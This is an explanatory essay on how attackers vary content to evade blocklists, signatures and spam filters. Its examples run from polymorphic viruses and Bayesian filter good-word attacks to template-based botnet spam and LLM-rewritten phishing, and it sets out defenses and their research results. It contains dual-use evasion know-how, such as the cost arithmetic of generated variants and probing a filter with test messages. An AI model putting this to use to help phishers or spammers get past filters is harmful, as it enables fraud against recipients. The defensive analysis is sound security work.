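# How cheap content variation defeats blocklists and signatures, and which defenses hold up

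## How blocklists and signatures work, and what a new variant costs

A blocklist is a list of known bad items, such as email addresses, web domains, advertising accounts or files, that a system refuses. A signature is a pattern that a defender takes from known bad content to recognize it again. Email providers, browser makers, advertising platforms and antivirus companies have relied on both for decades because lookups are fast and rarely block legitimate users. But someone has to notice and record an attack before the system can refuse it, so neither method protects the first targets. An attacker who can change whatever the defender recorded can evade both methods again until someone records the new version.

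A variant is an altered version of an attack that keeps its purpose but changes what the defense matches on. The exposure window is the time between an attack's first use and the moment the defense blocks it, and the money the attacker makes in that window has to pay for the next variant. The replacement cost is what the attacker must spend to carry on after a block. An operation's fixed elements are the parts that usually stay the same from one variant to the next, such as the bank account that receives the payments.

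For most of the history of spam and online fraud, a person needed hours to make a convincing new text or video. Generative models, which produce text, images, voices and video on request, have cut that time to almost nothing. This affects email spam, scam ads, and phishing (messages and pages that trick people into handing over passwords or card details). It also affects language models themselves, whose users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was set up to refuse.

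### One message, five kinds of filter

Suppose a phone company receives complaints about this text message: "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the $2 fee at parcel-fee.example today." The message is invented, as are all the scores and weights below.

The strictest way to stop it is to match its exact fingerprint, or hash. A hash function turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, and two different inputs almost never share one. The filter stores the number for the reported message and blocks any later message that produces it. This makes false positives (legitimate content or users that a system blocks by mistake) extremely rare, but any change to the input gives an unrelated number. The Computer Science Wiki, a teaching resource, gives an example using SHA-224, a standard hash function with a 224-bit output. The hash of "The quick brown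 fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 730e109b. With a period at the end of the sentence, it begins 619cba8e, and 111 of the 224 bits differ, about as many as between two random numbers. So if a scammer changes "$2" to "$3", the new message no longer matches the stored hash.

An approximate fingerprint can still match an item after small edits. The usual definition comes from *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), published by NIST, the US standards institute. It describes a generalization of hashing in which comparing two items gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or a no. The program breaks each item into small features, keeps a compact digest of them, and counts how many features two digests share. If the features are pairs of neighboring words, the parcel message has eleven, and changing "$2" to "$3" alters two of them. Nine pairs in each message still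 match, or 18 out of 22, for a score of 0.82. If the company blocks everything that scores 0.5 or higher, it catches this variant.

Matching on shared word pairs doesn't catch a rewrite. "We could not deliver your package. A small charge is due at track-parcel.example" has no word pair in common with the original and scores 0, though a reader would recognize the same scam. Breitinger and colleagues describe this weakness in matching on raw bytes, which assumes that things people perceive as similar also have similar encodings. Methods such as perceptual hashes, which match images by how they look, come closer to human perception but tend to need the most computation.

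A text pattern specifies certain words and allows other text between them. A narrow pattern might require "parcel is on hold" followed later by "pay". That matches the original and the "$3" version but misses the rewrite. A broader pattern might require "parcel" or "package" followed later by "fee" or "charge". That matches the rewrite too, but it also matches a real courier's notice such as "Your parcel arrives today. No fee is due."

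The company can also ignore the wording and put parcel-fee.example on a domain blocklist. The scammer then has to register another domain to get around the block, because rewriting the text no longer helps.

A classifier is a model that learns from labeled examples to judge new content without needing an exact match. In a very simple one, training gives each word a weight, and the filter adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose the weights are 1.3 for "fee", 1.1 for "pay", 1.0 for "charge", 0.9 for "hold", 0.8 each for "parcel" and "due", 0.7 for "package", 0.6 for "today", 0.5 for "deliver", 0.4 for "small", minus 0.9 for "arrives" and zero for every other word, and the filter blocks any message that scores 3 or more.

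| Message | Exact hash | Word pairs (blocks from 0.5) | Narrow pattern | Broad pattern | Domain blocklist | Classifier (blocks from 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scam | blocks | 1.00, blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks | 4.7, blocks |
| "$3" version | passes | 0.82, blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks | 4.7, blocks |
| Full rewrite, new domain | passes | 0, passes | passes | blocks | passes | 3.4, blocks |
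| Real courier's notice | passes | 0.11, passes | passes | blocks by mistake | passes | 2.6, passes |

The classifier performs best, partly because of the choice of weights. If the company lowered the threshold to 2.5 to be safer, it would block the courier. The scammer can also keep rewriting the message. "We have your package. Confirm your address at track-parcel.example" scores 0.7 and moves the request for money to the web page.

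### Broader patterns and innocent matches

There are many real cases like the courier's notice. In April 1996, the profanity filter at AOL, then a large internet provider, stopped residents of Scunthorpe, England, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Antivirus companies had already been struggling with a harder version of the problem for several years.

Signatures began with antivirus software. Early scanners searched each file for a couple of dozen strings, short runs of bytes from known viruses, according to *A Brief History of PC Viruses* by Alan Solomon, whose company wrote one of the first antivirus toolkits. In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote the first polymorphic virus, one that encrypts itself differently in each copy and varies the small routine that decrypts it. The longest string that all copies shared was two bytes, and in a later version one byte.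 Vendors had to write programs that applied logical tests to each file. Some vendors could not do this, and the tests flagged innocent files far more often than a 24-byte string did. Tequila, the first polymorphic virus to spread widely, began spreading in April 1991, and the major scanners could not all detect it reliably until September. In January 1992 a virus author known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a module that made any virus polymorphic. In tests described in *Hunting for Metamorphic*, most scanners at first missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Yet the engine did little harm. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus firm Certus, found that he could detect these viruses by looking for the engine itself, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) reported. Virus authors soon understood that a scanner that caught one Mutation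 Engine virus would catch them all, and only a dozen or two viruses ever used it.

The growing number of malicious files did more lasting damage to the signature method. The antivirus company Symantec saw over a million distinct malicious files in 2008, more than in all previous years combined, according to Griffin, Schneider and colleagues in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*. Most signatures were hashes, which typically covered one file each, so the list kept growing, and Symantec had to send it to hundreds of millions of users several dozen times a day. A string signature could cover many files, but engineers wrote these signatures by hand and often chose text that a malware author could easily change, such as a pop-up message or the author's own name.

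The researchers built Hancock, a system that searched malicious files for 48-byte code sequences that many of them shared. Shorter sequences would have covered more files but produced more false positives, and Symantec required a false positive rate below 0.1%. To stay under that limit, Hancock used a statistical model of legitimate software to estimate how likely each sequence was to appear in a legitimate program. It also discarded sequences that occurred in very dissimilar malicious files, since these probably came from shared code libraries that legitimate programs also use.

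How broad a signature can safely be also depends on whose machines it runs on. Symantec acquired an earlier technique of this kind from IBM in the mid-1990s and found that it raised many false alarms. According to Griffin and colleagues, the engineers explained that IBM's antivirus customers were mostly corporations, so IBM could collect a representative set of the software they ran, while Symantec's home users ran a much wider range. Similarly, a bank that gets few messages about parcels could use the broad pattern above, but a phone company could not.

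A signature can catch more variants without adding as many false positives if it matches the parts that an attacker cannot change. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song looked for such parts in worms, programs that spread over a network by exploiting flaws in other people's software. A virus author can scramble every byte because the virus sits in its own file, but a worm has to fit the server it attacks. It must contain the protocol keywords that lead the server to the faulty code, and usually a memory address that sends the server to the attacker's instructions. For one common technique, only six addresses worked across both the original Windows 2000 and its first update. The researchers surveyed more than fifteen flaws and found that exploiting nearly all of them required some fixed content.

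Each fixed piece was too short to serve as a signature alone, and the team found the address bytes of real worms in ordinary web traffic at an Intel laboratory. Their signatures therefore required several pieces to appear together. These signatures missed few worms and rarely matched innocent traffic, even when the team filled in the rest of the worm's code at random to imitate a perfect scrambler. Spam researchers later used a related idea to infer the template behind a campaign from a sample of its messages.

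A scam text is more like the virus than the worm, because it has to persuade a person and doesn't need any particular word to do that. The things a scammer can't freely vary are more likely to be outside the text, such as the domain they have to register or the account that has to receive the money.

### The Pyramid of Pain

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), security researcher David Bianco ranked such elements by how much it hurts an attacker to lose them. He wrote it after the security company Mandiant published a long report on APT1, a hacking group that Mandiant linked to a unit of the Chinese army. The report included lists of indicators, the traces by which a defender can recognize an intruder. Bianco observed that security teams talked far more about the list of domain names than about an appendix describing how more than forty of the group's tools behaved. He thought almost no one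 was using the indicators effectively.

Hash values are at the bottom of the pyramid. Adding one empty byte to the end of a file gives it a new hash, and Bianco doubted that hashes were always worth tracking. IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network, are the next level up. A capable attacker can change them at will, and one using an anonymizing service such as Tor may not even notice the change. Domain names are a little harder to change, because somebody must register, pay for and host them, and a new one may take a day or two to become visible across the internet. Still, many providers do little vetting of customers, and some charge nothing.

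Above the domains, blocking starts to take up the attacker's working time. A hacking tool may leave artifacts, such as a browser name with a stray space. If a defender blocks requests that carry this name, the attacker has to work out what gave the tool away and fix it. If the defender can recognize the tool even after moderate changes, the attacker has to find or write another one and learn to use it. Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top. These are the attacker's ways of working, such as stealing stored login credentials and reusing them on other machines. An attacker who can no longer do that with any tool has to learn a new way of working or give up.

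An indicator's rank depends partly on how the defender matches it. *The Pyramid of Pain* places approximate hashes at the level of tools, well above exact hashes of the same files, because approximate hashes still match after small edits.

The ranking is a practitioner's judgment, and Bianco did not measure how much each level burdens the adversary. The ranking is still in use. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) starts from the premise that detection higher up burdens the adversary more, and describes a method that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group, built on that premise in 2023. The middle of the pyramid is probably the most outdated part. Bianco considered the loss of a tool a real burden because somebody had to spend time developing a new one, and language models that write code have made that time much shorter. Fees and third-party checks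 have no similar reason to shrink.

### When an attack still pays

For an attacker who works for money, the pain comes down to a comparison. An attack pays as long as

earnings per hour × exposure window > replacement cost,

where replacement cost = content + identity + delivery channel + means of collecting money.

Content is the text, images, video or page that the target sees. Identity is the account or person whose name the attacker uses. The delivery channel, such as a domain, a phone number or a network of hijacked computers, brings the content to the target. The means of collecting money may be a bank account or a contract with a card processor. The cost of a new variant includes only the elements that the block forces the attacker to replace, so a bank account that still works after a hundred pages are blocked adds nothing to the cost of the next page.

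In another invented example, a fraudulent web page earns $20 an hour until a defender blocks it after one hour. The page's content costs $30 to make and its domain costs $10, and the block makes both useless. The attacker must spend $40 to replace them, and so loses $20 on each page. If a generative model supplies the content for nearly nothing, replacement costs only the $10 for a domain, and the attacker gains $10. If the content is still nearly free but each block also makes a $50 verified identity useless, replacement costs $60 and the attacker loses $40.

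| Case | Replacement cost | Result per page | Window at which the attacker breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade page | $40 | loses $20 | 2 hours |
| Generated page | $10 | gains $10 | 30 minutes |
| Generated page, each block burns a verified identity | $60 | loses $40 | 3 hours |

The last column divides replacement cost by earnings per hour, which gives the time the defender has to react. Against the handmade page, a block within two hours is fast enough. Cheap content cuts that limit to thirty minutes, so a defender who takes an hour to block a page is now too slow. Forcing the attacker to replace the identity raises the limit to three hours.

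An attacker who no longer makes each page by hand can put up five hundred at once. If each page still found enough victims to earn $20, the $10 gain per page would add up to $5,000.

An identity check protects less if the attacker can keep using the identity after a page is blocked. Suppose the defender blocks pages one at a time and closes the account only after several. An identity that lasts for five generated pages costs the attacker $10 per page, which exactly cancels the gain, and a sixth page makes the attack profitable again. How quickly the defender links a bad page to the identity and acts against it therefore matters at least as much as the price of the check.

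Generative models lower the content cost of a new variant, especially for content that used to be expensive, such as a presenter's face and voice or a plausible new brand. They make much less difference where the defense never matched on content. If the company in the earlier example blocks only domains, the scammer can reuse the old text on each new domain, so replacing the text cost nothing even before generative models. Models may also raise the earnings against which the cost is compared, since a more persuasive page can earn more per hour.

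An invented name and profile photo are content, which a model can generate immediately. An identity that somebody else has checked requires passing the check or renting the papers of a person who can. Advertiser verification, the identity check that some platforms require before an advertiser's ads may run, is based on this difference. A model doesn't reduce the registration fee for a domain or the price of a phone number, though both can be low. It also cannot open a merchant account, which requires a bank's agreement, and a bank that closes the account can cut off every page that collects money through it.

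## How spam filters coped with changing text

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) put the best response rate for spam at 15 replies per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalog. At that rate, a spammer earns too little to pay someone to write new text for each batch, so spammers have looked for ways to vary their messages automatically.

### Word lists and shared fingerprints

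Early filters searched for features people had noticed in spam. Graham, a programmer, spent about six months writing such rules for his own mail. Searching for just the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent were much harder to catch, and he lost more legitimate mail each time he made the rules stricter. He considered losing a legitimate message about ten times worse than letting a spam through.

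Other defenders had their mail servers report a fingerprint of each message they received to a shared database, such as the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse of 2000. A fingerprint reported by many servers pointed to a bulk mailing. Graham predicted that if this ever became a serious obstacle, spammers would turn to "mad-lib" text, in which a program fills the blanks of a prepared message with different words each time. Spammers did so within a few years. Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) write in *Botnet Judo* that template languages for spam appeared around 2004 as a way past the shared databases.

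### Bayesian filtering

Graham's own proposal was to let a program work out which words mattered. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in each collection. With collections of equal size, the spam probability of a word is

s / (s + 2g),

where s is the number of times it occurs in the spam and g the number of times it occurs in the legitimate mail. Graham doubled g to protect legitimate messages. He also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave 0.4 to words the filter had never seen.

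Here is how the filter would treat a short parcel scam, with invented counts:

| Word | Times in spam | Times in legitimate mail | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fee | 360 | 20 | 0.9 |
| parcel | 80 | 10 | 0.8 |
| today | 120 | 140 | 0.3 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these into one figure. The filter multiplies the three probabilities (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216), then does the same with one minus each probability (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014). It divides the first product by the sum of both, which gives 0.216 / 0.230, or about 0.94. Graham's filter blocked anything above 0.9, so it would block this message. In a longer message, it used only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5.

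Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, but it was trained on his own mail and these figures cover only his inbox. Graham considered training on one person's mail an advantage. His friends and colleagues often wrote about the programming language Lisp and spammers never did, so the word worked almost like a password. A spammer could not know which words would work that way for each recipient.

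The method also found clues that rule-writers would not have thought of. The code for bright red in a formatted email, "ff0000", was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic term. If spammers misspelled a word to get past a word list, the misspelling soon became stronger evidence than the word itself, since legitimate senders never used it. Graham later counted words separately according to where they appeared in an email. *Better Bayesian Filtering* gives "free" a spam probability of 98% in a subject line and 65% in the body.

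### Random text and good words

The method's weakness is that innocent words lower the score. If "Thursday" has a probability of 0.2 and the spammer adds it to the parcel message, the combined figure falls from 0.94 to 0.79 and the message gets through.

Spammers began to pad their messages with random words. Graham answered in his *Plan for Spam FAQ* that this would not be enough, because neutral words rarely make it into the fifteen words his filter counts and the incriminating ones stay in the message. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters. They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayesian filter, which treats words as independent of each other. The other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all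 the word weights together to separate the two classes. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labeling mistakes.

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Among methods that didn't require access to the filter, the one that needed the fewest words was choosing words much more frequent in ordinary English than in a public spam archive. With the best word list for each filter, 112 words were enough against the Bayesian filter and 149 against the other.

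A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed to add only 30 words. The spammer starts with one legitimate message and one spam, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds dictionary words one at a time to this borderline message, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. Graham had wanted a separate filter for each user partly to prevent this kind of tuning. Lowd and Meek's filters, like those of most large providers, served everyone, so a good word that worked once would work on millions of inboxes.

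More accurate filters were not always harder to evade. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the Bayesian one, but it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer who found those words needed only a few to evade it. Frequent retraining helped in Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests, especially when they counted the newest examples more than once.

Retraining, however, lets spammers influence what the filter learns. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed an experiment in which padded spam made a filter more likely to classify legitimate mail as spam. Nelson reported in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable by filling them with dictionary words, because the filter would learn to associate ordinary words with spam.

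### Botnet Judo

By the late 2000s, a handful of botnets, networks of hijacked computers each controlled by one operator, sent most of the world's spam. The operator sent each computer, or bot, a template that it used to write its own messages. Sending from thousands of ordinary computers also weakened sender blocklists.

Pitsillidis and colleagues turned the template into a weakness. They let captured bots run in a closed environment, recorded the spam the bots tried to send, and worked backward from the messages to the template. A template contains fixed text and two main kinds of blank, which programmers call macros. A noise macro inserts random characters. A dictionary macro picks a phrase from a list. Suppose a bot produces these invented messages:

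- Notice: your parcel is on hold. Ref xk4q. Pay today.
- Notice: your package is on hold. Ref 9bd2. Pay today.
- Notice: your delivery is on hold. Ref m07t. Pay today.

The system, called Judo, first looks for fixed text, meaning runs of at least six characters that appear in every message in the same order. Here it finds "Notice: your", "is on hold. Ref" and "Pay today."

Judo then classifies each blank between these runs. If the sample contains every phrase on the spammer's list, the pattern can list them all. If it contains only some, a list would miss later spam. Judo therefore calculates the chance that a phrase is missing from the sample. When the rarest phrase so far appears in a share f of m messages, that chance is at most (1 − f / (1 + f))^m, and Judo accepts the list only if this bound is below 1%. That takes 21 messages if the rarest phrase appears in a quarter of them, and about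 460 if it appears in one in a hundred.

Text that fails this test counts as noise, and Judo records only what kind of characters it contains and, if it never varies, its length. With enough messages, the pattern for the example would be:

Notice: your (parcel | package | delivery) is on hold. Ref (any four letters or digits). Pay today.

Judo builds similar patterns for the subject line and several other headers (the technical lines at the top of an email), and a message must match all of them. When a later message fits the fixed text but contains a phrase that isn't on the list, Judo adds it. Judo discards any pattern that has neither fixed text nor a complete list, because such a pattern could match almost anything.

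The researchers tested Judo on 10,676 real templates from the Storm botnet, generating 1,000 messages from each for training and 4,000 for testing. For campaigns that linked to a website, the patterns caught every test message. Storm's stock-tip spam was harder because the messages were short, had no links and were built entirely from long lists of phrases. For 99% of the stock-tip templates, the patterns still missed at most 0.22% of the messages. None of the patterns matched any of more than a million legitimate emails. The stock-tip results got much worse with fewer training messages, and with 100 Judo had to discard its pattern for 45% of the templates.

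In a test closer to real use, the team trained Judo on one bot and checked the patterns against spam from other bots in the same network. When Judo built each pattern from 100 messages, it missed between 0.13% and 1.13% of the spam from four botnets, including spam that arrived before a pattern was ready, and again blocked no legitimate mail. In an earlier test, however, patterns for the Rustock botnet that used only the subject and body matched legitimate emails at an average rate of up to 0.01%. Bots sent between 118 and 194 messages a minute, so collecting even 1,000 examples from one bot took less than ten minutes.

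Other filters did much worse on some of the same botnets. A Bayesian filter trained on general spam gave 96% of messages from the Waledac botnet, whose vocabulary was not in its training data, a score of zero. A commercial filter at the researchers' university caught 7.5% of the spam from Gheg, a botnet that sent German drug advertisements with links routed through google.com. But Judo's patterns could catch spam only from the botnets it was monitoring.

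### Patterns from web addresses

Xie, Yu and colleagues (2008), in *Spamming Botnets*, built patterns from the links in spam instead of the text. In a three-month sample of Hotmail messages, they found that the wording varied considerably within a campaign while the links led to the same or similar pages. About three quarters of spam contained a link. Spammers varied the links too, for instance by adding random words or the recipient's encrypted address to the end.

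The AutoRE system needed no hand-labeled examples. It grouped links by domain and looked for groups that at least 20 unrelated networks had sent in a burst of no more than five days. From each group it derived either an exact web address or a flexible pattern. The flexible patterns caught ten times as much spam as the exact addresses. They also produced 10 to 30 times fewer false positives than signatures that only required several fragments to appear together, an approach that had worked for worms. Web addresses are short and full of ordinary words, so a few shared fragments are weak evidence of spam unless the pattern also fixes their arrangement.

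AutoRE identified 7,721 campaigns and 580,466 spam messages, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Between 16% and 18% of the spam it found had passed well-known blocklists. Some of its patterns ignored the domain in a link and matched only the rest of the address. These caught 15 times as much spam as patterns tied to one domain, because they still worked after the spammer moved to a new domain. AutoRE could not detect spam without links, and links through a reputable service, like Gheg's, give these patterns less to match.

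### When a model rewrites every message

Judo depended on bots composing their spam from templates and on each campaign using only a few templates at a time. Pitsillidis and colleagues expected spammers to attack both conditions, for example by shuffling word order or giving each bot its own template. But they thought spammers could vary a message only so much, because subject lines and sales pitches had to stay roughly grammatical to sell anything.

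A language model removes most of that limit. It can write a thousand grammatical versions of the parcel message that have no sentence in common. Given such a sample, Judo would find no useful fixed text and discard the pattern, or it might build a pattern around text the messages share by chance. The word "your" with a space on each side has six characters, which is long enough to count as fixed text, and a pattern with little else in it could match a great deal of legitimate mail.

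Whether spammers use few templates depends partly on cost. In one campaign that members of the Judo team had studied, bots sent almost 350 million messages from nine templates. If using a model cost a hypothetical hundredth of a cent per message, rewriting each one would cost $35,000, which is a lot for a business that gets at most 15 replies per million. The same spammer could generate 10,000 versions for a dollar and have the bots choose among them at random. Defenders could still store each version as it appeared. By watching one captured bot that sends 194 messages a minute, they would see 63% of the versions after about 50 minutes and 99% after about four hours. The exposure window would grow from minutes to hours, though watching more bots would shorten it.

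Rewriting the message for each recipient already makes sense in phishing, where one victim can be worth far more than one spam customer. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which a program searched the web using each person's email address and wrote an email from what it found. The click rate was almost three times that of generic phishing, and personalizing the emails cost very little.

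Rewriting the text leaves the links and headers as they were, so patterns like AutoRE's keep working until the spammer changes those too.

### How much malicious email do models write?

The best measurement of LLM use in malicious email comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which studied malicious and unsolicited emails that the security company Barracuda collected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can know for certain who wrote a given message, so the researchers tested their detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Almost all of those must have had human authors, and they counted any that a detector attributed to a model as mistakes. This gave them a false positive rate for each detector, and they based their estimates on the most precise one.

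By April 2025, AI generated an estimated 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which the attacker poses as a colleague or executive and asks for a payment. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-generated emails were more formal and grammatical than the others, but no more urgent. Some spam messages looked like rewordings of each other, which suggested to the researchers that attackers were testing which version got past filters or drew more clicks. Hao, the study's lead author, told Wang (*AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, 2025) that attackers mainly used models to improve the writing and had not changed their strategies.

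These figures probably understate the use of models in this collection, since a detector tuned to avoid false alarms will miss some model-written text. They may not hold for other mail, because the emails came from one company's customers, most of them in countries where English is widely spoken. They also cover only emails that Barracuda had recognized as bad, so they don't measure how many rewritten messages went undetected. The data ends in April 2025, so the share written by models is likely to be higher now.

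### Testing filters on rewritten messages

Chen, Wu and colleagues made the widest comparison so far in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). They tested ten phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, on public collections of human-written and model-written messages, including some from models as recent as GPT-5.4. They did not retrain the detectors, and scored each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every judgment is right and about 0 when the detector does no better than guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on the model-written messages.

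| Detector | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet (academic) | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM (academic) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin (widely used open-source filter) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phishing Email Agent (industry) | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the human-written and model-written messages came from different collections, so some of the drop may reflect differences in subject or format. ScamLLM scored 0.57 on messages produced by one rewriting method and 0.01 on those produced by another, so a good result against one method is weak evidence of how a filter will do against the next.

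Some clues that filters relied on are weaker in model-written text. In the human-written collections, phishing used noticeably more persuasion than legitimate mail. That difference nearly vanished in the model-written collections, largely because the models made legitimate messages more persuasive too. Chen and colleagues also found that phishing caught only by SecureNet was much less likely to express urgency, mention a login or ask for information than phishing that the best industry detector also caught. A spammer can ask a model to leave out all three.

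Training a classifier on model-written text helps, at least against similar text. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* used 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o, and its style-based classifier reached 96% accuracy, according to Teesside University, which warned that the sample was small and came from a single model. When Chen and colleagues ran a style-based detector from that line of work on messages from six other generators, it scored between 0.15 and 0.23. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a detector that caught 98.96% of model-written phishing in its developers' own test, but a detector of the same design scored about zero on both kinds of message in the wider benchmark.

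Test messages can also be too easy to detect. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that its detector, which cleans up text before classifying it, did well on 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. The researchers had generated about 300 but discarded the rest, many of them because the models' safety training had made them unconvincing. An attacker with a less restricted model would not have had to discard so many.

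Classifiers that judge a message's purpose are more likely to catch rewritten spam, since a rewrite has to keep the purpose. The *Lightweight Defense Mechanism* paper describes a system that asks language models which persuasion tactics an email uses and compares the answers with those for known phishing. The paper reports that the system, trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail, reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 model-written emails. (F1 combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that were correct.) Cloudflare, which filters email for companies, uses language models at an earlier stage, to sort messages by theme. When it saw that many malicious emails imitated sales offers, it used the theme labels to collect examples of that type, including borderline cases that its older systems had struggled with.

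A language model can also judge messages directly. Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, detected 97.25% of the phishing in the larger of two tests and flagged no legitimate mail. In the same research, phishing emails that a model wrote without human help drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same rate as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group.

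Off-the-shelf chatbots are less dependable. Bartell (2026) gave three of them the same suspicious emails with the same instructions six times. ChatGPT processed every email, but its scores and categories varied widely between runs. Copilot processed fewer emails but was accurate and consistent on those. Gemini often returned partial or malformed answers. A mail provider would need consistent verdicts on every message, at a price that makes sense for mail that costs almost nothing to send.

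## Blocking spam by sender

A spammer who rewrites a message still has to send it from some computer. In 2006 Nick Feamster, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued in a university announcement that content filters were "fighting a losing battle" because spammers could change their text more easily than defenders could build filters. He wanted to judge mail by the network it came from, which he thought spammers would find harder to change. Mail servers had already done a simple version of this for years by refusing connections from known bad addresses.

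### How an address blocklist works

A machine that connects to a mail server reveals its IP address before it delivers any text, and the server can look that address up in a blocklist. As *SPAM* (2011) explains, the lookup uses DNS, the system that normally translates domain names into IP addresses. To check 192.0.2.25, for example, the server reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the blocklist, and asks DNS for the address of 25.2.0.192.blocklist.example. If the machine is on the list, DNS returns a dummy address such as 127.0.0.2. Otherwise it replies that no such name exists. The lookup takes very little computing power, and the server can refuse the connection before the message enters its network.

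Blocklist maintainers add addresses that network operators report or that send mail to a spam trap, a mailbox or domain that no real person uses. They also have to decide when to remove an address, because it may pass to an innocent user. Listings lasted from 30 minutes to more than a year, according to *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting* (Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, 2007).

Blocklists worked very well against open relays, mail servers that forwarded messages for anyone. Owners left them open so that staff could send mail while traveling, for example, and spammers used them to hide where their mail came from. A relay usually kept the same address for a long time, so a listing stayed useful. The listing also blocked the owner's legitimate mail, which gave the owner a reason to close the relay. Ramachandran and Feamster wrote in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of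 Spammers* that blocklists had nearly eliminated this way of sending spam by 2006. Pitsillidis and colleagues say that this success forced spammers to move to botnets.

### Thousands of senders, a few messages each

A botnet gives the spammer thousands of addresses, and each one needs to send very little. If 100,000 bots each send one message to each of 1,000 domains, the botnet sends 100 million messages. Each domain receives only one message from each bot, so its operator has little reason to report any particular address.

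Ramachandran and Feamster found this pattern in more than 10 million spam messages that reached a domain with no real users over 17 months. Most bots sent the domain fewer than 100 messages in that time, and about three quarters were active only once, for less than two minutes. About 80% of the spam came from addresses on at least one of eight blocklists, but even the most aggressive single list missed about half. A few spammers briefly hijacked large blocks of unused IP addresses to send spam. These figures cover mail to only one domain, and the same bots were probably sending to many others.

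*Can DNS-Based Blacklists Keep Up with Bots?* (Ramachandran, Dagon and Feamster, July 2006) studied the lookups that mail servers made when bots contacted them. According to a blog summary, *Can DNS Blacklists keep up with Bots* (2007), more than 60% of the bots prompted lookups from just one domain each. About 10% prompted lookups from many different domains, and only 5% were on the blocklist. The summary doesn't make clear whether that is 5% of all the bots or of the widely noticed ones, but either way the list missed the great majority.

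In a 2007 study, Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala checked the senders of spam caught in two spam traps against two respected blocklists, Spamhaus and SpamCop. Neither list included the addresses that sent 35% of the 384,521 messages at the first trap and 10% of the 172,143 at the second. A month later, Spamhaus still had not listed the addresses behind 20% of the first trap's spam and 8.5% of the second's. Most of the addresses it did eventually list had gone unlisted for about two weeks, by which time a campaign could be over.

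Faster reporting would not have closed the whole gap. On any given day, about 10% of the addresses sending spam to a group of 115 domains had not appeared in that month's records, so even a blocklist built from all of those records would have missed them. Blocking every unfamiliar address would have stopped some legitimate mail too, since legitimate mail servers sometimes change addresses and some mobile users send from new ones.

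Botnet operators also consulted the blocklists. Ramachandran, Feamster and Dagon (2006) showed in *Revealing Botnet Membership Using DNSBL Counter-Intelligence* that operators looked up their own bots to see which were still usable, and proposed finding botnets by watching for these lookups. Virus Bulletin's *Kelihos checks machines' IP addresses against DNS blacklists* (2013) describes a botnet that assigned each machine a role based on whether its address was listed. But the same article notes that the lists still blocked a large share of spam. Listing an address takes so little effort that blocklists remained worthwhile even though they missed many bots.

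### Blocking by sending behavior

Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala proposed recognizing bots by where they send mail. Bots in the same botnet tend to send to similar lists of targets, and a new bot will do the same even if its address has never sent spam before.

Their system, SpamTracker, counts how many messages each address sends to each receiving domain within a few hours. It sorts known spammers into groups with similar counts and takes the average of each group. A new sender's score against a group is

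(r · c) / |c|,

where r is the list of the sender's counts, c is the group's average, r · c multiplies the two counts for each domain and adds up the results, and |c| is the square root of the sum of c's squared entries. The sender's final score is the highest it gets against any group.

Suppose the bots in one group send an average of 4 messages to domain A, 4 to B, 2 to C and none to D. Then |c| is √(16 + 16 + 4) = 6. A new bot that sends 2, 2, 1 and 0 messages to those domains scores (8 + 8 + 2) / 6 = 3. A small shop that sends 5 messages to D scores 0.

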